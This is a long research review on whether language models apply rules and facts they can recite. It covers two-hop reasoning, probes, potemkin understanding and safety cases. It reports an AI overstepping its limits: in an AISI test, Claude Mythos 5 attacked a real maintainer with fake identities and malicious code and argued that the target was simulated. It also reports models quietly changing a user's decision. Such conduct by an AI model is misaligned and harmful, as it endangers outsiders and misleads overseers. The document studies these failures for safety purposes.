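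The bridge signal is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, so it may not be a useful warning sign for testers. It accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. When the researchers looked at each task separately, the intermediate answer often appeared clearly in failures as well as successes. It looked clearer in successes when they pooled all the questions, but they think that difference probably comes from the uneven mix of tasks.

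The results of Biran and colleagues show how weak the signal is. Suppose a tester gives LLaMA 2 7B a set of questions, half of which it will get right. The bridge entity is unreadable in 44% of the successes and 59% of the failures. If the tester can't read it for a particular question, the chance that the model will answer correctly falls only from 50% to 43%:

0.44 / (0.44 + 0.59) ≈ 0.43

For Llama 3 8B, it wouldn't change at all.

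A model can use an intermediate answer that is visible in its hidden states. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this by moving hidden states between tasks with the same first step. For example, Llama might be translating the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish when it receives a state from a run in which it was translating the opposite of "philosophical" into German. If that state contains "practical" in a form the model can use, the model should move towards the Spanish for "practical", which neither run had asked for. On average it did, although the original answer weakened far more than the new one strengthened. The effect was smaller in tasks about companies, and it was not clear in arithmetic tasks.

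The direct route may be less common in ordinary use than in this study. The researchers gave the model ten worked examples, such as film titles with years, and never mentioned directors, to avoid nudging it towards working in steps. Asking explicitly for the birth year of a film's director might make the model more likely to identify the director.

The direct route could also cause errors when a fact changes. If a model has linked a film to a year without going through the director, correcting its record of who directed the film may leave the old year in place. Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't test this, or their expectation that a model working in steps would cope better with new combinations.

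### Predicting failures from the single facts

All the methods so far need the model to process the joined question. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (*Adversarial Concept Search*, 2026) tried to predict failures from the two simple questions alone. If this worked well, a developer could search a huge number of combinations and write tests only for the ones most likely to fail.

The method relies on an idea called superposition. A model represents more concepts than its hidden state has numbers, so it can't give each concept a completely separate direction. In theory, this overlap needn't cause errors, because only a few concepts are active at once. But Lu and colleagues argue that real models decode their hidden states imperfectly, and that two active concepts with similar directions can interfere with each other.

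They measure the overlap with the cosine of the angle between two hidden states. Its absolute value is 0 when the states are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. For *n* concepts with directions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the interference is:

interference = maxᵢ (1/*n*) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)|

To measure interference, one adds up each concept's overlaps with the others, divides by *n* and takes the largest result. With only two concepts, this is half the absolute cosine between their directions, so ranking pairs by interference is the same as ranking them by absolute cosine.

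To predict whether a model can give the birth year of the author of *1984*, the researchers ask it separately who wrote *1984* and what year George Orwell was born. They save the hidden state at the last word of each question and subtract the average state for questions of a similar kind, which removes what those questions have in common. Then they measure the angle between the two results. A smaller angle means a higher predicted chance of failure.

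The test used 26 sets of two-hop questions, most of them from Khandelwal and Pavlick, and included only questions where the model got both parts right. The table compares the overall failure rate with the ranking's precision, which is roughly the share of flagged questions that are real failures, averaged over shorter and longer lists. A random ranking's precision would equal the failure rate.

| Model | Failure rate | Precision of the ranking |
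|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.4% | 87.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 78.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.3% | 69.9% |

The ranking beats chance in all three models, but a tester who followed it would find only about five to ten more failures per hundred questions than one who chose at random. For individual questions, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was between −0.15 and −0.21, so interference accounts for 2% to 4% of the variation. The paper also reports correlations of around 0.9 in strength, but these use average accuracy in groups of questions, and averaging hides most of the unpredictability of individual answers.

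Part of the advantage may come from recognising hard tasks. The failure rate varies greatly between tasks, so a method that only identified the hard ones would also beat the overall rate. Lu and colleagues found that the pattern held within groups of questions whose hidden states were similar, which suggests that task difficulty isn't the whole explanation. A stricter test would compare the ranking with one based on each task's own failure rate.

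The method works only if the researchers subtract the right averages. Without this step, the precision for Llama fell to 77.8%, slightly below chance, and the correlation changed sign. They grouped similar questions for Llama by inspecting its hidden states, and used an automatic procedure for the other two models. They also used a tenth of the data to choose which layer to read. A tester therefore needs answers to some joined questions to set up the method, which can then make predictions about other joined questions that the model has never processed.

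Two further experiments support the idea. In one, the researchers trained very small models to follow commands such as "jump twice", and withheld some combinations from training. Interference predicted errors better than chance in all 11 settings where the models made enough errors, but not too many, for a fair test. In a comparison, it also predicted errors better than the frequency of the words or of their combinations in the training data in 11 of 13 settings.

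The other experiment treated answering in another language as a kind of join. A model might know the capital of Spain in English and be able to write Dutch, but fail when asked for the capital in Dutch. Llama 3.2 3B failed 21.9% of the Dutch questions, and the ranking's precision was 41.9%, a much larger improvement over chance than on two-hop questions. The ranking beat chance in all ten languages for this model and in 19 of 20 tests on two other models. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B. That model was trained on a lot of Chinese text, so it may store some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English fact with the language.

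These results don't establish that interference causes the failures, because the researchers didn't change the angle between two facts and check whether the answer changed. The method also doesn't identify which facts belong together. The tester must already know that George Orwell wrote *1984* to ask for his birth year.

### Knowledge that a model's answers don't show

*Inside-Out* (2025) tested whether models have factual knowledge that their answers don't reveal. The researchers showed a model questions paired with possible answers and trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's hidden states, to tell which answers were correct. They then compared how well the probe ranked the answers with how well the model's observable outputs did.

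In all three models tested, the classifier found more knowledge than any method based on outputs, by a relative average of 40%. For example, if the outputs put the right answer ahead 50% of the time, the classifier would do so 70% of the time. Knowledge that the outputs fail to show is different from unintegrated knowledge, which a model does produce when asked directly. If a model can already name both Lennon and Ono, a tester learns little from a probe that detects the same two facts.

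Such a probe would be more useful on the joined question. If it ranked Yoko Ono above other candidates when the model wrote something else, that would suggest the model had joined the facts but failed to express the result. Biran and colleagues' finding that the right answer can be read inside a model that answers wrongly also suggests this. But a probe must be trained on examples with known answers, and even if it can read Ono from a hidden state, the model's later layers may not be able to.

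Of the probes described in earlier sections, Mehri and Schütze's predicted well which facts a model could build on, but Johnston and colleagues' couldn't distinguish combining facts from memorising.

### A patching test that found almost nothing

Yu and colleagues, who studied long chains of dates, tried to transfer success from one question to another. They paired 16 four-date questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly with 10 six-date questions that it failed despite knowing the dates, making 16 pairs in total. For each pair, they copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one, at ten layers in turn. None of the 160 swaps produced the successful question's answer. Swaps at a few of the middle layers had the largest effect, making two of the 16 failing runs decline to answer.

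They cite this as evidence that the problem lies in how the model generates its answer and not in what it has stored, but the test is too weak to support that conclusion. The hidden states at the end of the prompts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer. Yu and colleagues explain that these states mostly reflect the prompt's fixed template, so replacing one with another would change very little. The states may still have carried information specific to each question, since Lu and colleagues found that subtracting the background shared by similar prompts can reveal meaningful differences.

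The position was also a poor place to look for the join, because Qwen3 wrote up to four sentences of reasoning after the prompt and may have compared the dates while writing them. The two questions in each pair were different, so even a successful swap would have shown only that a hidden state can carry an answer from one question to another, not that Qwen3 had joined the dates in the failing question.

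### What each method can detect

The table shows what a tester could learn from each method. For methods that look for joining, a false positive is a sign of joining in a case where the model fails. For methods that look for failures, it is a warning about a case where the model succeeds. A false negative is a missing sign of joining when the model succeeds, or a missing warning when it fails.

| Method | What it detects | Reported errors | What the tester must already know | Largest model |
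|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues | Intermediate steps in one answer and, with a swap, whether they affect it | Gives useful insight on about a quarter of prompts; no rate of false positives | Not the facts to draw the graph, but an alternative fact for the swap | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed |
| Reading the bridge entity with Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues | Whether a hidden state represents the bridge entity | Finds it in 41% to 78% of failures; misses it in 25% to 54% of successes | The bridge entity | Llama 3 70B |
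| Back-patching, Biran and colleagues | Failures that the model's own information can repair | Leaves 34% to 68% of failures unrepaired; lucky repairs not measured | The right answer | Llama 3 70B |
| Reading the bridge entity with the logit lens, Khandelwal and Pavlick | Whether the model forms an intermediate answer | Often finds it in failures and misses it in successes; no overall rates | The bridge entity | OLMo 2 13B |
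| Interference, Lu and colleagues | Pairs of known facts that the model is more likely to fail to join | On average, 13% to 30% of flagged two-hop questions are false alarms | Both facts, and some joined questions with answers | Qwen2.5 14B |
| Probe for unexpressed knowledge, *Inside-Out* | Facts that hidden states reveal better than answers do | Not measured for joined facts | Correct answers for training | Three models, none tested on joined facts |
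| Swapping states at the end of the prompt, Yu and colleagues | Whether that state carries the answer to another question | No transfers in 160 swaps, so no evidence that it can detect a join | The answers to both questions | Qwen3-8B |

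## Models that state a rule and then break it

Unlike missing a two-hop question, breaking a rule the model can recite may benefit it, for example by letting it finish its task.

Take the shop whose model gives the refund period as 14 days and then approves a refund on day 20. It could have gone wrong in three ways:

- Recall failed. The model never retrieved the 14-day limit while it was handling the request.
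- Connection failed. The model retrieved the limit but didn't work out that the purchase was 20 days old, or that a "goodwill credit" counts as a refund.
- Another aim prevailed. The model recognised that the limit ruled out the refund, but satisfying an angry customer counted for more.

Changing the prompt should help to tell these apart, because each explanation predicts a different result.

| Change to the prompt | If recall failed | If connection failed | If another aim prevailed |
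|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rule | Model complies | Little change | Little change |
| Say that the rule covers this case | Model complies | Model complies | Little change |
| Make the customer calm | Little change | Little change | Model complies |

These tests are imperfect because repeating a rule also emphasises it, which could lead a model to follow a rule it had already been weighing against something else. Written reasoning provides further evidence, since the model must have recalled any rule that appears there, but a rule may also have influenced the answer through latent reasoning without being written down.

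### Defining a concept and failing to apply it

In the simplest cases, the model has no obvious reason to break the rule. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and then tested whether the models could use them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then seemed to recognise that its lines didn't rhyme.

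The researchers' main target is the practice of testing models with exams written for people. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to expose the error. To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any human interpretation agreeing with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of legend, if:

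*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*

The experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. The potemkin rate is the share of questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Like the compositionality gap, it is an error rate calculated only for cases where the model first answered the prerequisite questions correctly.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then failed 40% of the requests to produce an example under given constraints, and 40% of the requests to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. When judging whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The published rate for this task is 55% because the error rate was doubled so that guessing would score 100%.

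Failed recall is an unlikely cause, because the judging questions named the concept. The models also had no apparent goal that conflicted with answering correctly. The remaining explanations are that they failed to connect the definition with the example or that they lacked the skill. Rhymes and syllables depend on sound, which a model that reads text as tokens learns about only indirectly, so it may know what a rhyme scheme requires and still be bad at finding rhymes. Lack of skill is a much weaker explanation for errors in game theory, which doesn't depend on sound.

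Some of the labels for psychological biases are also open to dispute. Mancoridis and colleagues had behavioural scientists label 40 responses from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a model that reasonably disagreed with a label would be marked wrong. The framework also assumes that people who can define a concept can use it. The researchers say they "have faith" in this, but plenty of students can recite a definition and then misapply it. The finding that models misapply concepts they can define is therefore better supported than the claim that no human would fail in the same way.

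Written reasoning fixes most two-hop failures but may help less here. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, was better than DeepSeek-V3 at judging examples, about equal at producing them and worse at editing them. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

### Answering questions and carrying out tasks

A model may use its knowledge in conversation but not when carrying out an instruction. *Pander Score* (2026) compares how 18 models treated doubtful claims in these two settings. In one instruction, a doctor who may have misread a patient's symptoms asks for a report supporting discharge. Every model went along with doubtful claims more readily when an instruction assumed they were true. Flagship models' deference scores rose by 11 to 49 points.

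Going along with a user's assumptions is often reasonable, so the study counted only instructions where it seemed important for the user to have an accurate view. The result still has two possible explanations. The model may have put being helpful ahead of being accurate, or the instruction may not have prompted it to check the claim.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) largely rules out failed recall. Language models acting as judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict. When the evidence conflicted, they could decline to take a side, but they sometimes took one anyway. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side 33 times and had listed opposing evidence in 23 of those cases. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, since a judge can reasonably list a weak objection and then discount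 it, but the models can't have overlooked evidence they had just written down.

Models can also change a user's decision while appearing to carry it out. In one test from *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a model spent ten turns helping a founder with concerns about taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In some runs, the model wrote an email announcing a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later. Most changes the researchers found elsewhere were milder and kept the central decision. The researchers ran this test 15 times per model, always with the same conversation, so it shows that models can do this but not how often they do it in general.

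The founder's decision was in the latest message, so the model didn't need to recall it. Perhaps the earlier conversation influenced the response more than the decision did, or perhaps the model was biased toward a different course for the company.

Asking the model afterwards wouldn't settle the matter, because models tend to give in when challenged and might confess to a motive they never had. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how AI agents respond when they are falsely accused of making mistakes. In one case, the project's records supported a limit of 64 simultaneous connections, but a teammate kept insisting that the limit was eight, citing a policy nobody could find. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the records again and left the setting alone. Across the tests, Sonnet 5 stuck to the evidence 86% of the time, and the larger Claude Opus 5 did so 76% of the time.

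### The attack during a safety test

The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst one, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

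AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards against cyberattacks. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits. Mythos 5 therefore broke a rule that it should have learned in training. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the model to believe it couldn't succeed without exceeding its limits. But it also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

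Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were, it might have known the rule against harming outsiders but not realised that it applied. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, written for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation.

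On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary so that it doesn't run out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue its task from the edited summary, with another program generating made-up results for its actions, or asked it about the maintainer.

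With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the clarifications did not change what it did, and even with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The number fell to 3 out of 25 only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". A run counted as continuing if the model prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action.

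Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

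### Which explanation fits

Mythos 5 attacked even though the clarifications stated that the maintainer was real. Its answers show that it could use the clarifications.

A model that can state a rule may still have failed to think of it while working. Asking whether an action would harm a real person reminds the model of that harm, so a good answer doesn't show that it had harm in mind during the task. In the runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. The effect of the explicit ban also fits this explanation. But the ban gave Mythos 5 a new order about one particular action as well as reminding it of a general rule, so it could also have changed the decision of a model that had considered the harm and chosen to go ahead.

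In at least one run, Mythos 5's reasoning did mention possible harm. The model wrote that a real user was active in a public discussion it planned to exploit and that it should be careful, but then reasoned that the situation was "presumably staged".

Many of Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer wasn't real were bad. When the researchers asked about this, it often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file in their projects. It also argued that the exercise must be solvable, so its designers must control the maintainer. This argument assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In some answers, although the year was 2026, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial.

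Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had merely been bad at connecting the rule with the case, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning". They suspect training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions allowed them to finish their tasks, but they lacked the training details needed to check.

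The list of invalid arguments may be somewhat one-sided, because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and a bad argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true. The arguments also come from the model's answers to questions, not from the reasoning behind its attacks, although a preliminary look at its reasoning while answering found similar patterns.

In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step. The further it got with the task, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. The aim of finishing the task may therefore have outweighed the rule and also led the model to abandon the belief that made the rule apply. In that case, the competing aim caused the failure to connect the facts, so the two explanations can't be fully separated. This would also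 explain why adding facts to the summary didn't help, since the model could find reasons to dismiss them.

The replays varied the facts but kept the task the same, so they can't show how strongly the competing aim affected the result. One could test this by giving Mythos 5 an easy, legitimate way to finish the task and seeing whether it still attacked. A larger evaluation by the same team offers some indirect evidence. The team placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

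| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
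| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons come from the models' written reasoning and are only indicative, since many runs involved more than one. Even so, GPT-5.5's perfect record looks less reassuring given that it stopped mainly because the attack seemed impractical. Mythos 5 also usually held back because of an obstacle, so the rule seems to have had little influence on it even when it complied.

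The figures for the newer Claude models are hard to interpret for a different reason. These models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested; Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

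Anthropic had similar incidents in its own tests, in which a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. In these tests, however, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which gave it some reason to think that its targets weren't real. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic still found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion.

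### Does the part that talks control the part that acts?

In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argues more broadly that the part of a model that talks to the user doesn't seem to control the part that writes code or prose. The talking part seems keen to obey and apologises when it hasn't. He bases this on his own use of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

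He compares the talking part to Schulenburg, Germany's ambassador to the Soviet Union in 1941. Schulenburg wanted good relations and passed on reassurances from Berlin that he probably believed. He learned of the German invasion only hours before it began. He wasn't lying, but anyone who judged Germany's intentions by his manner would have been badly misled. A model's promise to follow a rule could likewise involve no intent to deceive and still be poor evidence of what the model will do.

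In replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 condemned the attack when asked about it and carried it out when left to work. This seems similar to Schulenburg's case, except that he gave false reassurances because Berlin withheld information from him. Mythos 5 had the same summary both times, and only the request differed.

In a more modest explanation, Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This requires only a single network that training has shaped unevenly, not separate parts. A possible remedy is to do more of the training on long tasks.

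Another objection to any theory of a hidden agent behind a model's visible character is that the network produces its output one token at a time, so a hidden planner would have to be reconstructed for each token. The AISI case doesn't require such a planner, because Mythos 5 wrote out its plans in its reasoning. Yudkowsky's analogy could still hold without one, though. He describes the ambassador as one "execution path" through Germany, and a network could process conversation and work along different paths without containing two agents.

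His title is too strong if taken literally, because words sometimes control what a model does. The explicit ban stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs. In the larger evaluation, Opus 5's reasoning rejected one attack as "categorically out of scope", and the model didn't carry it out.

The replays don't show whether a model's own judgement could restrain it in the same way, because the answers condemning the attack and the attack itself came from separate runs. One could test this by asking Mythos 5 whether the attack would harm a real person, and then letting it continue its task with its answer in view. If it stopped, the failure would resemble a two-hop question that a model gets wrong until it writes out its reasoning. If it carried on, a competing aim would be the better explanation. This remedy may not help much, since the models in *Cherry-pick Override* often wrote down the opposing evidence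 and then ruled against it.

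## A safety case that rests on the model knowing a rule

Before releasing a model, a developer has to use its behaviour in tests to argue how it will behave in use. A safety case sets out that argument in full. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and they later spread to aviation, self-driving cars and other fields where failures can kill.

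A safety case states an objective, argues that the system meets it, gives evidence for the argument and specifies the conditions under which it holds. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer must not only present good test results but also explain why they are relevant and sufficient. Critics say that safety cases can create false confidence, since a good one is hard to write and review.

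Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide the possible arguments about AI into four kinds:

- **Inability.** The model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control.** The model couldn't cause one given the restrictions around it, such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference.** Trustworthy AI advisers judge that the model is safe.

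An argument about rules belongs under trustworthiness, and Clymer and colleagues give following the developer's specified rules as an example of trustworthy behaviour. They require the developer to test this behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances and show that it will continue after release, and they don't accept the model's knowledge of the rules as proof.

One of their templates does depend on what a model knows. Its two claims are that the model would represent internally whether its actions were harmful, and that it believes they are harmless. Clymer and colleagues expect that supporting these claims will require fundamental research advances. The UK AI Security Institute's incident suggests a further difficulty, because Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the false belief that its target was simulated.

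### What published cases rely on

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 is one of the newest published arguments of this kind. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside summary, breaks the report's argument about misalignment into eight claims. The most important is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably can't deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Several other claims depend on it. If a model couldn't hide serious misbehaviour, Anthropic's not having seen any is evidence that there is none. Other claims are that Anthropic would probably catch and stop harmful actions, and that it has considered the main ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe.

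Anthropic had used similar kinds of evidence earlier in the year. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) drew on experience with previous models, the incentives in training and tests of alignment. Its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview assessed capabilities including opaque reasoning and secret keeping. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic said it used the term "risk report" because it wasn't claiming to have achieved a predetermined level of risk.

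OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They also require a member of another team to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and they give each senior reviewer a veto, as Bu Shuqing (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn.

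*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents an inability argument about cyberattacks.

No one appears to have published a safety case arguing that a model is safe because it knows a rule. But a company could easily rely on this reasoning informally, for instance by quizzing a customer-service model on company policy before deploying it.

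Regulators may not see such reasoning. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers still don't have to disclose how they decided what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing. In the UK, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists safety evidence before release and independent verification among the gaps in regulation.

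### An invented example: the privacy rule

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant that can look up patient records and answers messages from staff, patients and relatives. Its developer argues:

*The assistant will not disclose patient records because it knows the privacy rule.*

The rule forbids sharing a patient's health information with anyone outside their treatment team unless the patient has agreed. A man writes that he is driving his brother to an appointment on Tuesday and asks which clinic to go to. The appointment is at the HIV clinic. The message doesn't mention records or privacy, but naming the clinic would reveal the brother's diagnosis.

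The developer's argument works only if four claims are true.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence from earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can recite the rule | It states the rule correctly when asked | Seven models defined concepts correctly 94% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B stated edited formulas correctly 97% of the time. |
| It recognises a case under the rule | Asked whether naming the clinic would reveal a diagnosis, it says yes | The seven models misjudged about 28% of examples of concepts they had defined. Qwen applied the edited formulas correctly 37% of the time. |
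| It brings the rule to bear unprompted | It considers privacy although the man asked only for directions | Llama 3.3 70B used a false baking temperature in tasks that didn't mention it. But models that attacked real people in replays of the UK incident mentioned the harm in only 11% to 57% of runs. |
| It acts on the rule | It doesn't name the clinic | Mythos 5 usually said that its attack would harm a real person, yet continued it. |

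Asking the assistant to recite the rule tests only the first claim. The second is close to a two-hop question, since the assistant has to connect the appointment to the clinic and the clinic to the diagnosis. It may do this when asked about privacy and still fail to when asked for directions. Looking inside the model wouldn't reliably show whether the second claim holds, because researchers often find the intermediate answer both when a model fails and when it succeeds.

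Feakins and colleagues criticise one published sketch of a safety case for linking evidence directly to a claim with no argument to connect them, and the developer's argument has the same kind of gap. A reviewer writing OpenAI's dissenting report could accept that the assistant recites the rule perfectly and still ask for evidence of the other three claims.

The evidence also has to bear on the conclusion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the nonprofit evaluator METR judged that one section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that a survey about how people used the models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Similarly, a quiz on the privacy rule would provide little evidence about disclosures.

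### How much testing the example needs

Suppose each claim holds in 99% of the cases where the previous ones hold. The assistant then gets through all four steps in:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 96% of cases

That leaves about 39 failures in every 1,000 cases where the rule matters. Not every failure would lead to a disclosure, since the assistant might not know which clinic it is or might decline for another reason. Still, the combined result can be poor even when each of the four results looks excellent.

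Showing with 95% confidence that a step is at least 99% reliable also takes about 300 independent tests without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the assistant would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Testing the steps separately uses tests inefficiently. If each of the four steps passes all 300 of its tests, the developer can put an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1% per step at 95% confidence, or about 4% overall. But the chance that all four limits are right is only about 81%, if the four sets of tests are independent. Running the same 1,200 tests on the whole behaviour, with no failures, would give an overall limit of about 0.25% at 95% confidence.

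These calculations assume that the tests resemble the cases the assistant will handle. Three hundred rewordings of the brother's question would provide evidence closer to that of one test than of three hundred, no matter how many the assistant passed.

Real assistants also have more than one rule. Suppose this one has 50, including a rule that every appointment reminder must state the time and place. The reminder rule and the privacy rule seem unrelated until a reminder for the HIV clinic goes to a phone that a family shares. With 50 rules, there are:

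- 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs
- 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 groups of three

Running 300 tests on each combination would take 367,500 tests for the pairs and 5.88 million for the groups of three. Most combinations probably never matter, but the developer would have to know which ones to skip, and might well have skipped the pair of privacy and reminders.

A low average failure rate can also hide a combination that always fails. If the assistant failed every time on 12 of the 1,225 pairs and never on the rest, its average failure rate across pairs would be about 1%. A developer who chose a pair at random for each of 300 tests would miss all 12 bad pairs about 5% of the time and leave at least 925 pairs untested.

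### Testing the whole behaviour

The developer could set the four claims aside and test whether the assistant discloses records. Testers would give it realistic work, with messages from relatives, reminders to send and forms to fill in, and count the disclosures. The argument would no longer depend on what the assistant can recite. Balesni and colleagues recommend a similar change for research on monitoring. Researchers would move beyond two-hop questions, give AI agents whole tasks and test whether another model catches misbehaviour by reading the agents' reasoning.

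This reply offers better evidence than the others, but it has limits. Clymer and colleagues warn that conditions after release may differ from those in the tests, and that inputs too rare to appear in a test may still occur in use. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic had tested its models extensively, but after the incidents of 2026 it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low".

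To cover combinations that nobody has tried, the developer could set aside a random sample of rule pairs before training. People who had no part in the training would then write realistic situations for those pairs. It would be better to find the weak pairs in advance, but the available techniques offer little help. Ranking facts by interference, as described earlier, did only slightly better than random choice.

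Feakins and colleagues have a deeper objection to relying on tests of a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. The hospital could similarly build its software so that the assistant can look up an appointment only after the patient has logged in. The assistant then couldn't give the brother the clinic's name, whether or not it thought about privacy. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument, and it covers untested combinations of rules as long as the login system works. It can't cover everything, because the assistant needs access to some records to be useful. After helping a doctor with a patient's file, for example, it could still disclose too much in a letter to the patient's employer.

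### Having the model restate the rule as it reasons

If a model often fails to think of a rule while working, the developer can train it to look for relevant rules before it answers. OpenAI introduced this method for its o-series reasoning models in *Deliberative alignment* (2024).

Earlier methods used written rules to grade or label examples, but the model learned only from the examples. It had to work out the intended behaviour for itself and might never see the text of the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches both the rules and how to reason about them:

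1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives a model a set of requests along with the safety rules that apply to each, and collects answers whose written reasoning refers to those rules.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what remains. The model has to learn to recall the rules, because they are no longer in front of it.
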